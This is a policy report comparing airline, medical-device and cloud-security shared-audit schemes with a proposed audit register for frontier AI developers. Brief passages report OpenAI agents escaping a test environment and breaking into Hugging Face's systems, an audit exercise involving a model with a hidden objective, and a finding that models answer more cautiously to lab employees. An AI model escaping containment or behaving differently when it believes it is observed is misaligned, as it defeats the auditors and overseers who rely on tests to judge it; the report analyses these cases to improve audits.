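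Each airline still decides whether to work with a partner, and some do a lot of checking first. Another speaker at the forum described assessing every codeshare audit that IATA conducted and auditing IATA itself. This is less work than visiting every partner, but much more than looking up a name on a list.

Regulators also still make their own decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses IOSA when it approves foreign codeshare partners, and the EU's aviation agency uses it when it authorises foreign airlines to fly to Europe. IATA also has agreements with 31 national authorities that acknowledge the benefits of IOSA, which is a weaker commitment than promising to accept the audit.

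IATA says airlines have avoided more than 6,400 redundant audits by sharing reports. That figure is hard to check, because an airline that requests a report might not have sent its own auditors otherwise. The evidence is better for the ground-services programme. Twenty-one airline groups reported in 2024 that they had cancelled 446 audits because of it.

### Are airlines on the registry safer?

Airlines on the registry have had fewer accidents per flight than other airlines in every period for which IATA has published a comparison. The first two rows below come from IATA (2023). The 2024 figures come from AirlineRatings' *Understanding IOSA*, which takes them from IATA's safety report, and the 2025 figures come from IATA (2026).

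| Period | Accidents per million flights, on the registry | Accidents per million flights, not on the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2005, as of 2023 | 1.40 | 3.49 |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 |
| 2024 | 0.92 | 1.70 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |

The gap is real, and IATA regards it as a demonstration that IOSA improves safety, but the audit may not have caused it. Airlines that already have good procedures can pass more easily, so safer airlines are more likely to join. Airlines on the registry may also fly newer aircraft, use better airports and answer to stricter national regulators.

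IATA's own numbers support this doubt. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 2025. Airlines on the registry had 30 of these, including 21 that involved IATA members. Combined with the published rates, these counts imply that registry airlines outside IATA had nine accidents in roughly 1.5 million flights, or about six per million. That is more than twice the rate of airlines not on the registry. Nine accidents in a single year are too few to conclude that the audit does nothing for these airlines. But in 2025, at least, the registry's good record came entirely from IATA members, which differ from other airlines in many ways besides the audit.

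The small numbers are also why the gap changes so much from year to year. Only 21 of the 2025 accidents involved airlines not on the registry, and five fewer would have cut those airlines' accident rate from 2.55 to about 1.9.

Airlines on and off the registry have both become safer. According to Gallagher (2023), an insurance broker, the five-year average for airlines on the registry fell from 1.90 accidents per million flights in 2013 to 0.88 in 2022, and for the others from 4.07 to 2.37. Something other than IOSA must have helped the airlines off the registry, and it probably helped those on it as well. A better test of IOSA's effect would follow airlines before and after they joined the registry and compare them with similar airlines that stayed out.

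Gallagher also observed that each additional audit improved safety less as airlines got better at complying. IATA has responded by concentrating audits on each airline's areas of highest risk. The 229 audits of this type in 2025 found twice as many faults on average as conventional ones, even though auditors checked fewer requirements. The older audits had evidently spent a lot of time on things airlines were already doing properly, and a long AI standard could easily lead to the same waste.

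### Five medical regulators use one audit

A company that sells heart monitors in five countries could face five inspections of the same factory. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit can replace most of them. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the program as equal partners. After a three-year pilot, it began full operation in January 2017. The EU, Britain, Singapore and the World Health Organization take part as observers, and seven other regulators, including those of Kenya and South Korea, are affiliates, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

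The five countries can share an audit without having identical rules. Auditors start with ISO 13485, the international standard for managing the quality of medical devices, and add national requirements on matters such as reporting injuries and registering factories. They apply only the requirements of countries where the manufacturer sells its devices or plans to. When a regulator changes its rules, the programme revises its instructions to auditors.

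In February 2026, the United States wrote ISO 13485 into its regulations. The revision also added criteria for AI devices with a "predetermined change control plan", according to MedDeviceGuide. In such a plan, the manufacturer states in advance how it will update a device after approval. Frontier developers also change their products after an audit, so they could use similar plans.

The manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial auditor, and the regulators are not party to the contract. But the regulators decide together which auditors are eligible. They observe three of an auditor's audits before giving it full recognition, and assess it again every year, according to MDSAP (2017) and MDSAP's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). The observers may not help the auditor, and they judge the auditor's work rather than the manufacturer's. An auditor has to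 know all five countries' rules, and its recognition counts in all five. This goes further than ordinary accreditation, because the regulators who will rely on the audits have watched the auditors work.

The auditor shares its results with the regulators, but the regulators do not publish a list of participating manufacturers, so a hospital that wants to know whether a supplier has passed must ask the supplier. Regulators can therefore share audits without a public register, but the arrangement is less useful to hospitals.

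Each regulator makes its own decision about what to do with the results:

| Country | How the regulator uses the audit | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Usually doesn't audit a manufacturer again | May audit any manufacturer if necessary |
| Brazil | May accept the audit in place of its own inspection of makers of higher-risk devices | Inspects again if the manufacturer failed its last Brazilian inspection |
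| Canada | Requires the certificate before it licenses any device above the lowest risk class | Decides whether to license the device |
| Japan | May skip a site visit or accept the report in place of many documents | May visit or ask for more documents after reading the report |
| United States | Accepts the report in place of a routine inspection | Investigates suspected problems and carries out inspections linked to the approval of certain devices |

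Canada mainly needs the certificate, but the other four countries base their decisions on the full report, so a scheme that issued only certificates would have worked only for Canada.

### How auditors grade a fault

Auditors in many industries call a failure to meet a requirement either "major" or "minor". That is too crude for five regulators who have to decide how to respond to a fault in a factory they have not visited. MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) therefore sets out a scale from 1 to 5, which the auditor applies to each fault as follows:

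1. Start with 1 point if the fault affects safety only indirectly, such as a gap in record-keeping, or 3 points if it affects safety directly, such as a flaw in sterilisation.
2. Add a point if a recent audit found the same fault.
3. Add a point if the company lacked a required procedure and also failed to do what the procedure should have covered.
4. Add a point if the company put faulty devices on the market.

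The total could reach 6, but the highest grade is 5.

In one example from the guidelines, a manufacturer sells a device in Australia, Canada and the United States, and the device causes an adverse event in Canada. The manufacturer reports it to the Canadian and American regulators but never considers telling Australia, because its written procedure does not mention Australian reporting rules. This fault starts at 3 points, and the lack of a written procedure for Australian reporting would raise it to 4.

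If an auditor finds one grade 5 fault, or more than two grade 4 faults, it has to alert the regulators within five working days. A fault keeps its grade after the manufacturer fixes it, so the record still shows how serious it was. The programme deliberately does not combine the grades into an overall score, since each regulator may care about different faults.

The auditor still has some discretion, because many faults could fall under more than one requirement. In those cases, the guidelines tell auditors to choose the requirement that gives the highest grade. An AI scheme could adopt a similar scale fairly easily. An out-of-date training record at Fernhill, the invented developer, might get a 1, while releasing a model that had failed a safety test for the second time would get a 5.

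### What the medical pilot found

The pilot from 2014 to 2016 is unusually good evidence about shared audits, because the regulators set targets beforehand and published the ones they missed. They checked 108 reports and found that 88% met the programme's rules on format and content, above the target of 70%. But when four regulators each read the same 61 reports to see whether they could base a decision on them, only 36 reports (59%) were usable by all four, short of the 80% target.

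The regulators had also planned to measure how often they reached the same conclusion from the same report. They dropped this test because each applied different rules, so agreement was not a realistic goal. Many of the unsatisfactory reports became usable once the auditors supplied more information. Three of the four regulators met the target individually. The programme later made its report template more specific. The organisers of an AI scheme should expect similar trouble at first and test draft reports with regulators and insurers before certifying anyone.

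The regulators had hoped manufacturers would volunteer about 330 sites for the pilot, but they got 161. This may be partly because Canada's older audit system was still available. In December 2015 Canada announced that MDSAP would replace it. According to the pilot report, this was likely to bring in more manufacturers.

The pilot didn't measure whether devices became safer or how many hours of auditing the programme saved. The rules for calculating an audit's length generally keep it within the combined time of the separate inspections it replaces, but they don't guarantee that it will be shorter.

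### US agencies reuse one security package

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's system for checking the security of cloud services. Agencies often want the same service, and without a common system each would have to check it separately.

Under the older of FedRAMP's two routes, a cloud provider first finds an agency willing to sponsor it. The provider puts in place a long list of security measures from a government standard and pays an independent assessor to test them. The results go into a package of documents, which the sponsoring agency reads before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. After a final review, FedRAMP adds the service to its public marketplace. A second agency can then read the same package and give its own approval without ordering another assessment.

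So every agency still makes its own decision, which is sensible because a service secure enough for a public website may not be secure enough for tax records.

Agencies have often reused packages. By September 2021 they had reused the authorisations of 239 providers more than 2,700 times (U.S. Congress), or about 11 times per provider. In the year to September 2025 they gave 350 reuse approvals, compared with 131 new authorisations (FedRAMP, 2025). A reuse approval still takes an agency some work, and these counts don't show how much time or money reuse saved.

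The costs are also unclear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Cloud Security* (2024) that estimates for getting a single authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Agencies and providers calculated their costs in different ways, and few had recorded what they actually spent. So although the idea behind FedRAMP is sound, no one can say how much it has saved overall.

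Getting onto the marketplace was slow. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In late 2024 a new provider could expect it to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor. Nearly 90 services were waiting for a final review, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that year. Most providers built a separate government version of their service, which FedRAMP itself considers more expensive and often worse than the commercial one. The delays also weakened the system. Nine agencies told the Government Accountability Office that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation.

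### Why agencies hesitated to go first

The agency that sponsors a cloud service does the most work, and every later agency benefits. Several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied entirely on other agencies' work, according to the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group that FedRAMP quotes. This was reasonable for each agency, but it left new providers without sponsors.

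Some agencies were also reluctant to rely on each other's reviews, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Congress created a legal presumption that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for other agencies and set up an advisory committee whose duties include finding ways to increase reuse. Neither step would have been necessary if agencies had always trusted each other's work. A software industry association complained in 2023 that FedRAMP had failed to reduce duplication for providers, though its members had an interest in a faster process.

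An AI register in which developers pay for their own audits would mostly avoid the shortage of sponsors. Regulators would still be reluctant to accept someone else's audit, because they would get the blame if a model caused harm.

### FedRAMP's redesign

In March 2025 the government announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route that doesn't require a provider to have a sponsor. Software checks the provider's security automatically where possible, and agencies can follow the results over time instead of reading many documents that soon go out of date. After two rounds of pilots, FedRAMP opened the route widely in the summer of 2026, and it will stop taking new applications under the old route on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

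FedRAMP certification now has four classes, from A to D. A provider can start with less documentation and monitoring, then move up as agencies show interest, according to FedRAMP (2026). This helps small companies, but a buyer who sees "FedRAMP Certified" has to check the class.

The redesign also usually lets a provider make a significant change to its service and tell its customers, without waiting for approval. Approval was required under the old rules and could take 4 to 12 months, according to the software association. AI developers would welcome the same freedom, since they change their models often. But an agency might learn of a harmful change only just before it happened, or afterwards, so the new approach depends on good monitoring.

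FedRAMP had cut its final reviews to under 30 days by September 2025, partly by moving nearly all its staff to the backlog and partly by no longer trying to remove every risk itself. Reviewers now make sure that agencies have the information to judge the risks, so some of the work has moved to the agencies.

The first full Class C certification under the new route came only in early November 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), so it is too early to know whether agencies will trust these certifications more than the old ones. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell, because in July FedRAMP stopped publishing how often agencies reuse each certification. But the marketplace now shows each certification's history and marks services that are still fixing problems as "In Remediation", which are both improvements.

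FedRAMP has prioritized some AI services, including ChatGPT, which it added in September 2025. FedRAMP certification covers how securely a company runs the service and protects government data. An agency that wants to know whether the model gives accurate answers or could help someone build a weapon needs a different examination.

### What the three schemes share and AI lacks

Each of the three schemes has a common standard, detailed enough for a distant reader to know what the auditor checked. Frontier AI has no equivalent, since ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company set its own limits on risk. In 2024, *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing systems from other industries with the needs of AI. At the time, the methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, or for auditing a developer's security, were still unstandardised and required a lot of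 expertise. Multiple-choice tests of a model's knowledge were more standardised, but they reveal much less about how dangerous the model is.

The schemes also have auditors that every relying party accepts. METR comes closest in AI, since it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but no group of regulators or insurers has agreed to rely on its findings. Stein and colleagues recommend that government bodies run the most sensitive model tests themselves and leave audits of governance and much of security to private firms under public supervision. They expect a country like the United States would need hundreds of government staff for this. Their study describes how other industries divide the work without measuring which division is most effective, but the recommendation is consistent with the medical device programme, where regulators trust private auditors partly because the regulators have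 the expertise to supervise them.

In all three schemes, organizations that rely on an audit can see more than the certificate. Airlines can request the full IOSA report, medical device regulators receive the audit report from the auditor, and US agencies can read the security package. Access is much more limited in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI can remove confidential material from their assessors' reports, and under the Illinois law even the attorney general may receive only a redacted copy. Some secrecy is necessary, but IATA's system would be a reasonable model for AI, with a public list and full reports for approved readers who can keep them confidential.

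Finally, each scheme has a central body that can remove participants that fall short. IATA can take an airline off its registry, FedRAMP can withdraw a certification, and the medical regulators can jointly drop an auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance could delete a developer's entry from its STAR Registry, but the developer would lose little, because few buyers insist on one. By contrast, an airline that leaves the IOSA registry loses its IATA membership, and a manufacturer without an MDSAP certificate can't get a Canadian licence for most devices. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have comparable power only if governments or large customers refused to deal with developers that failed its audits, and none has yet promised that.

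## How much duplicated auditing a register could remove

A register that opened today would have few audits to replace, because only one law will require frontier developers to have an outside safety audit, and that requirement starts in January 2028. These developers mostly face repeated paperwork, whereas airlines, device makers and cloud providers already faced repeated checks when their industries began to share audits. How much duplicated auditing a register could remove later depends on how many other organisations start ordering audits and how similar those audits are.

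### Who asks a frontier developer for proof

| Who asks | What they want | Is an outside examination compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | No |
| Illinois | Much the same documents | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| European Union | Risk assessments, security measures, incident reports | No, though the voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
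| US government testers | Access to models before release | No, developers agree to it |
| Government buyers | Proof of security, such as a FedRAMP package | Often, for security |
| Business customers | Questionnaires, certificates, promises in contracts | Depends on the customer |
| Insurers | Evidence of how often systems fail and what failures cost | Depends on the insurer |

The rules overlap most in the documents they require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer that already complies with the California and New York laws will need only modest changes to its documents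 for Illinois. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a single framework meant to fit all three states' laws. Developers can evidently avoid a good deal of repeated paperwork without a register.

Outside examinations overlap less. California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The EU's code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators. According to CSIS, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. It looks at what the models can do and what that means for national security. The Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a company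 followed its own framework, so neither examination could replace much of the other.

The rules also cover different risks. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws and the EU code all fully cover information security. Only the code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, and the state laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots altogether. A European regulator could therefore reuse an American auditor's work on how Fernhill, the invented developer, protects its model weights, but would need to order more work on whether the model manipulates people.

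Business customers may become the largest source of repeated requests. The state laws put no duties on them, but the new documents and audits are likely to change vendor contracts and pre-purchase checks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Once Illinois audit reports exist, the hospital group that wants Fernhill's model will probably ask for one, as will every other careful customer. Fernhill can send them all the same report for almost nothing, but answering each customer's follow-up questions could be expensive.

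A Michigan bill would also require outside audits, though CSIS says it isn't close to approval. The number of models above the states' computing threshold could grow from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 in 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to forecasts that Mondaq cites.

Congress could remove some of the overlap by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would override the three states' rules. One set of rules would save developers more work than any agreement between states to accept each other's audits. But the act would also create some overlap. The June draft required one kind of examination, a compliance check by licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill would require two kinds for the very largest developers, and both examiners would have to read the same framework.

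### A formula for the saving

Suppose *m* relying parties would each order a full audit of Fernhill, and each audit costs *c*, including the time of Fernhill's own staff. Without sharing, the total cost is *mc*.

Now suppose the later parties accept what they can from the first audit. A fraction *s* of each party's requirements is the same as the first party's. Each later party spends *v* on reading the first report and deciding whether to trust it, then pays (1 − *s*)*c* to have the remaining requirements audited. The total falls by:

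**saving = (*m* − 1)(*sc* − *v*)**

In an example with invented numbers, five relying parties each want an audit that costs $1 million, 60% of the requirements are shared, and checking the first report costs $50,000. Five separate audits would cost $5 million. With sharing, the first party still pays $1 million, but the other four pay $450,000 each, made up of $400,000 for the requirements that the first audit didn't cover and $50,000 for checking. The total is $2.8 million, a saving of $2.2 million.

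The saving is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Saving |
|---|---|
| No change | $2.2 million |
| Two relying parties instead of five | $550,000 |
| 10% of requirements shared | $200,000 |
| 5% of requirements shared | None |
| Checking costs $400,000 because Fernhill redacted much of the report | $800,000 |
| Fernhill won't share the report | None |
| AI does most of the auditing, so an audit costs $100,000 | $40,000 |

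A common standard is the most useful thing a register's founders could agree on, because it would raise the shared fraction. Without one, the fraction could be low even if every audit covers the same topics. If two auditors test the security of model weights in different ways, a regulator that trusts only one method can't reuse the other auditor's result. California's accountancy board warned in 2025 that the state's plan for AI auditors would lead them to carry out audits inconsistently, according to a legislative analysis on CalMatters.

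Secrecy could easily eliminate the saving. A 2026 investigation at OpenAI shows how little an outsider may be able to reuse. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. An insurer with a different question would have needed a new investigation, and OpenAI might not have allowed one.

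The number of relying parties is easy to exaggerate, because the formula counts only those that would otherwise have paid for a full audit. The hospital group would not have spent $1 million examining Fernhill. It would have sent a questionnaire or bought the model without examining it. The group would benefit from the better evidence a register provides, but it wouldn't save $1 million. The airlines' count of avoided audits has the same problem.

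AI could also reduce the saving from a register. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will take over many compliance tasks, including running evaluations and compiling reports. If audits became ten times cheaper but deciding whether to trust someone else's audit still cost the same, relying parties would often do better to order their own. I expect that checking to get cheaper too, but probably by less, since much of it involves judging the auditor.

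### What audits cost and who can do them

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is cheap for a frontier developer. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, quotes $20,000 to $40,000 for the first year's audits, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. ISMS.online's *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?* puts the British price for a company with more than 250 staff at £30,000 to £50,000 or more, for 10 to 20 days of auditing. Elevate Consult and ISMS.online both sell services to companies seeking the certificate, so these are rough market figures. At these prices, avoiding four repeat audits would save Fernhill less than the salary of one good engineer.

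Deeper examinations cost more, but published prices are scarce. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the nearest estimate. Under a strict draft of the EU's rules, it put outside evaluation at about €101,000 for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and €410,000 for one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. The estimate drew on expert interviews and costs in other regulated industries, since the non-profits and academics who did most evaluations at the time weren't charging market prices. It is also three years old, and testers now have to examine agents that work for hours with many tools. The $1 million in the example is therefore only a plausible order of magnitude for a frontier audit.

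Running a register costs money as well. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the 2025 version of its plan to register AI auditors, according to the analysis on CalMatters. That included building a website, handling complaints and helping to enforce the rules. If a register of developers cost the same and saved each developer $2.2 million a year, it would need three to five developers for the savings to cover its costs. There are only a few more frontier developers than that, so a register would benefit from keeping its staff small or sharing an existing organisation's.

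The shortage of qualified auditors may matter more than money. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify under the Illinois requirements in the short term, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, makes a similar argument but goes too far in suggesting that the law forbids research relationships between auditors and developers. The law forbids financial interests, which some research relationships don't involve.

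In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Few organisations could assemble one such team for Fernhill, let alone five. This shortage of experts is the best argument for sharing audits, even if Fernhill can easily afford the fees, because the fifth security specialist to read the same access logs could have been looking for faults at another company.

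### What a second audit can catch

Removing duplicate audits also removes chances to find a problem. If Fernhill's model has a serious fault and any one audit has a 60% chance of finding it, a single audit will miss the fault 40% of the time. Three independent audits will all miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Real auditors aren't fully independent, because they read the same research and may use the same software. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three share a blind spot, so that they either all find the fault or all miss it. The chance that they all miss it is then halfway between 40% and 6.4%, or about 23%. The two extra audits still help, but only half as much as if the auditors were independent.

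Auditors with the same limited access are especially likely to miss the same problems. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. Hiring two more teams with the same limited access might not have helped.

Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments using small neural networks as stand-ins for auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings each network could see, how many questions it could ask and how large it was. More questions and a larger network helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different question. Most of the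 benefit in spotting lies by large language models came from the first level of access to their internal workings. Two of the three experiments used simple models the researchers had trained themselves, so the results are only a rough guide to frontier audits, but they suggest that a second auditor should bring something the first one lacked.

According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who they appear to be talking to, and give more cautious answers to employees of AI laboratories. An auditor working from a developer's offices might therefore see better behaviour than a hospital would.

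Repeating tests can also expose the testers' mistakes. The institutes that tested Llama 3.1 noticed the error in Singapore's maths score only because they had two other scores to compare it with.

Auditors should therefore do the document and control checks once and share the results. These include checking whether Fernhill's safety committee met, whether staff completed their training, and who has permission to copy the model's weights. Two competent auditors who look at the same records should reach the same answer, so the second adds little. Relying parties should still recheck a sample, because otherwise a careless first auditor would mislead all of them. Part of the $50,000 in the example pays for this rechecking.

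Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is worth repeating because the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and imagination. Brundage and colleagues argue that loosely structured testing remains essential for finding new kinds of failure. They also want a broad pool of auditors, partly so that the whole system doesn't depend on one set of methods.

Repeating only the adversarial testing needn't cost much. Suppose it accounts for $200,000 of the shared work in the example, and two of the later parties order their own tests. The saving falls from $2.2 million to $1.8 million, and three teams attack the model instead of one. If one developer in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and the tests have the same chances of finding it as the audits above, the extra $400,000 is worth spending if a missed fault would cost more than about $24 million on average. A 3% chance that the fault leads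 to a $1 billion catastrophe would be enough to justify the tests, since it amounts to an average cost of $30 million.

### Small developers

Small developers fall below the Illinois revenue threshold, so a register will affect them mainly through their customers, and it could help or hurt them.

A certificate could replace many questionnaires. Suppose a small company spends £600 of staff time on each customer's questionnaire, and a certificate would halve that. If the certificate costs £12,000, the company breaks even after 40 questionnaires. A company that sells to hundreds of businesses would gain a lot, but one with six large customers would lose money unless the certificate also brought in new business.

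Costs are higher for small companies relative to their size. ISMS.online gives a range of £8,000 to £15,000 for companies with up to 50 staff. A firm of ten that paid £8,000 would spend £800 per employee, while a firm of 1,000 that paid £50,000 would spend £50. The Future Society's estimates show the same pattern among developers of large models. The total investment in its largest model was about 33 times that in its smallest, but the cost of complying with the draft EU rules was less than twice as high. Compliance cost 1.34% of the investment in the smallest model and 0.07% in the largest.

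Even a cost of 1.34% wouldn't stop a company that can spend €61 million on a model, and The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, called the costs negligible. Costs are a greater danger to a start-up that adapts someone else's model for a few thousand pounds. If hospitals began to shortlist only certified suppliers, the start-up would have to pay for a certificate before its first sale. Large competitors could easily afford the fee and might welcome it because it would make it harder for start-ups to enter the market.

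A register could also help that start-up, which often can't answer its customers' questions about how the underlying model was tested and how well the model's developer protects data. If it built its product on Fernhill's model, it could refer customers to Fernhill's entry and pay only for an examination of what it had added. The entry would have to cover the version of the model that the start-up uses, and Fernhill would have to let the start-up's customers see enough of the audit report to rely on it. Buyers could help by accepting a published self-assessment for low-risk products, such as a tool that drafts appointment reminders, and insisting on a certificate only where a failure could seriously hurt someone.

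## When a listing tells buyers something, and when it misleads

A hospital that shortlists only certified suppliers assumes that careless developers can't easily get the certificate. This holds only if careless developers fail the audit more often than careful ones, or find passing so expensive that they don't try. Otherwise, a listing mostly shows that a developer paid for an audit.

### The odds that a listed developer is careful

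Suppose 1,000 AI developers apply for certification, 70% of them are careful, and 90% of the careful ones pass the audit. If careless developers pass 60% of the time, the list contains 630 careful developers and 180 careless ones. A listed developer then has a 78% chance of being careful, only slightly better than the 70% a buyer could have assumed without the list. If careless developers pass only 10% of the time, the list contains 630 careful developers and 30 careless ones, and the chance rises to 95%.

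| Careless developers that pass | Chance that a listed developer is careful | Chance that a developer that failed is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 30% | 88% | 25% |
| 10% | 95% | 21% |

If every careful developer passed the audit, the share of careful developers on the list would rise only from 78% to 80%. Failing more careless developers would raise that share much more, even if the audit also became harder for careful ones. An audit that passed 60% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would produce a list on which 93% were careful, but it would leave 280 careful developers off.

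These figures assume that every developer applies. Careless developers may be more eager to apply, because they have more need to reassure customers. Suppose all the careless developers apply but only half of the careful ones do. If 60% of the careless developers pass, the list will have 315 careful developers and 180 careless ones. A listed developer then has a 64% chance of being careful, so a buyer would do better picking at random from all developers.

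Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Applied to developers, the rule is:

**P(careful | listed) = P(listed | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(listed)**

The left side is the chance that a listed developer is careful. It exceeds P(careful), the buyer's starting estimate, only if careful developers are more likely to be listed than careless ones, meaning P(listed | careful) is greater than P(listed | careless). In the last example, 45% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones were listed, so the condition fails.

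Cost can also keep careless firms off the list. Suppose a certificate brings in $5 million of extra sales. A careful developer spends $500,000 on the audit and paperwork, while a careless one would also need $8 million of safety work to pass. The careless developer stays away, so buyers can correctly infer that a listed developer is careful. Both would pay the same audit fee, so the difference between them comes entirely from the safety work, which the careful developer has already done.

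If the certificate's value rises to $10 million, the careless developer has a reason to apply. Buyers benefit if it does the work the certificate requires. But if it can pass by spending $1 million on well-written documents, it will probably do that instead. A listing that buyers value highly therefore needs a stricter audit than one they ignore. Self-assessments are a weak check because describing good safeguards costs a careless company about as much as a careful one.

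Companies that fail a management-system audit can usually correct the faults and then get the certificate, so most persistent applicants for ISO/IEC 42001 certification probably pass eventually. A certificate can still be informative if the auditor checks whether the company has really corrected the faults.

### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier that knows exactly how good each company is may prefer not to tell buyers. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a profit-maximising certifier that learns each firm's quality and reports honestly, but chooses how much detail to report. In a range of situations, a certifier with no competitors makes the most profit by revealing only whether a firm exceeds some minimal standard.

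Suppose the value of developers' services to a buyer is spread evenly between nothing and $10 million, and buyers can't tell what any one developer's services are worth. The certifier charges just under $5 million and lists every developer that pays. Buyers assume that an unlisted developer has something to hide and offer it nothing. They offer a listed developer $5 million, the average. Even the worst developer will therefore pay to be listed, so buyers learn nothing from the listing, and the certifier collects nearly all the money they spend.

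If the certifier published exact scores instead, a developer worth $3 million wouldn't pay more than $3 million for its score. The most profitable single fee would still be about $5 million, but only the better half of developers would pay it, so the certifier's income would halve.

The best developers lose from this arrangement because buyers treat them as average. A rival certifier could attract them by offering exact scores, and Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, a follow-up that Lizzeri co-wrote, lets firms choose how much quality to produce. A monopoly certifier then has to reveal more, because firms wouldn't invest in quality that buyers never learned about, but it still reports results imprecisely.

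The extreme result depends on buyers treating unlisted developers as worthless, and AI buyers don't do that. OpenAI has no AI certificate on the STAR Registry, yet it sells to large businesses. But the general pattern is familiar. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that give companies a pass or fail label, such as the American product-testing company Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The paper also contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance met a standard, with its EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances and gives their exact energy use. The Valid-AI-ted badge on the STAR Registry is closer to Energy Star, since it doesn't show buyers the score.

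### Trust seals and half a million websites

In the early 2000s, people shopping online couldn't easily tell an honest website from a dishonest one. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold privacy seals that approved sites could display. Edelman investigated whether those sites deserved more trust than others.

He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It installed each program it found on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman then compared the results for about 529,000 popular websites with the lists of seal holders:

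| Group | Websites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways than simple sites.

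TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so a bad site could get its seal without changing much. There were only two reported revocations in its first ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study by arguing that its process was rigorous. It said that about 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. But a 12% failure rate helps buyers only if the applicants that fail are the less trustworthy ones, which these figures don't show.

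TRUSTe's better defence was that its rules did not cover everything SiteAdvisor tested. They put no limit on how much email a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single address entered there received 485 emails a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have complied with the rules that TRUSTe checked. TRUSTe could also point out that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so SiteAdvisor's tests were closer to what mattered to them.

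BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about businesses. Its members did better, but the comparison rests on only three bad sites, too few to rule out chance. The closer examination also caused a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

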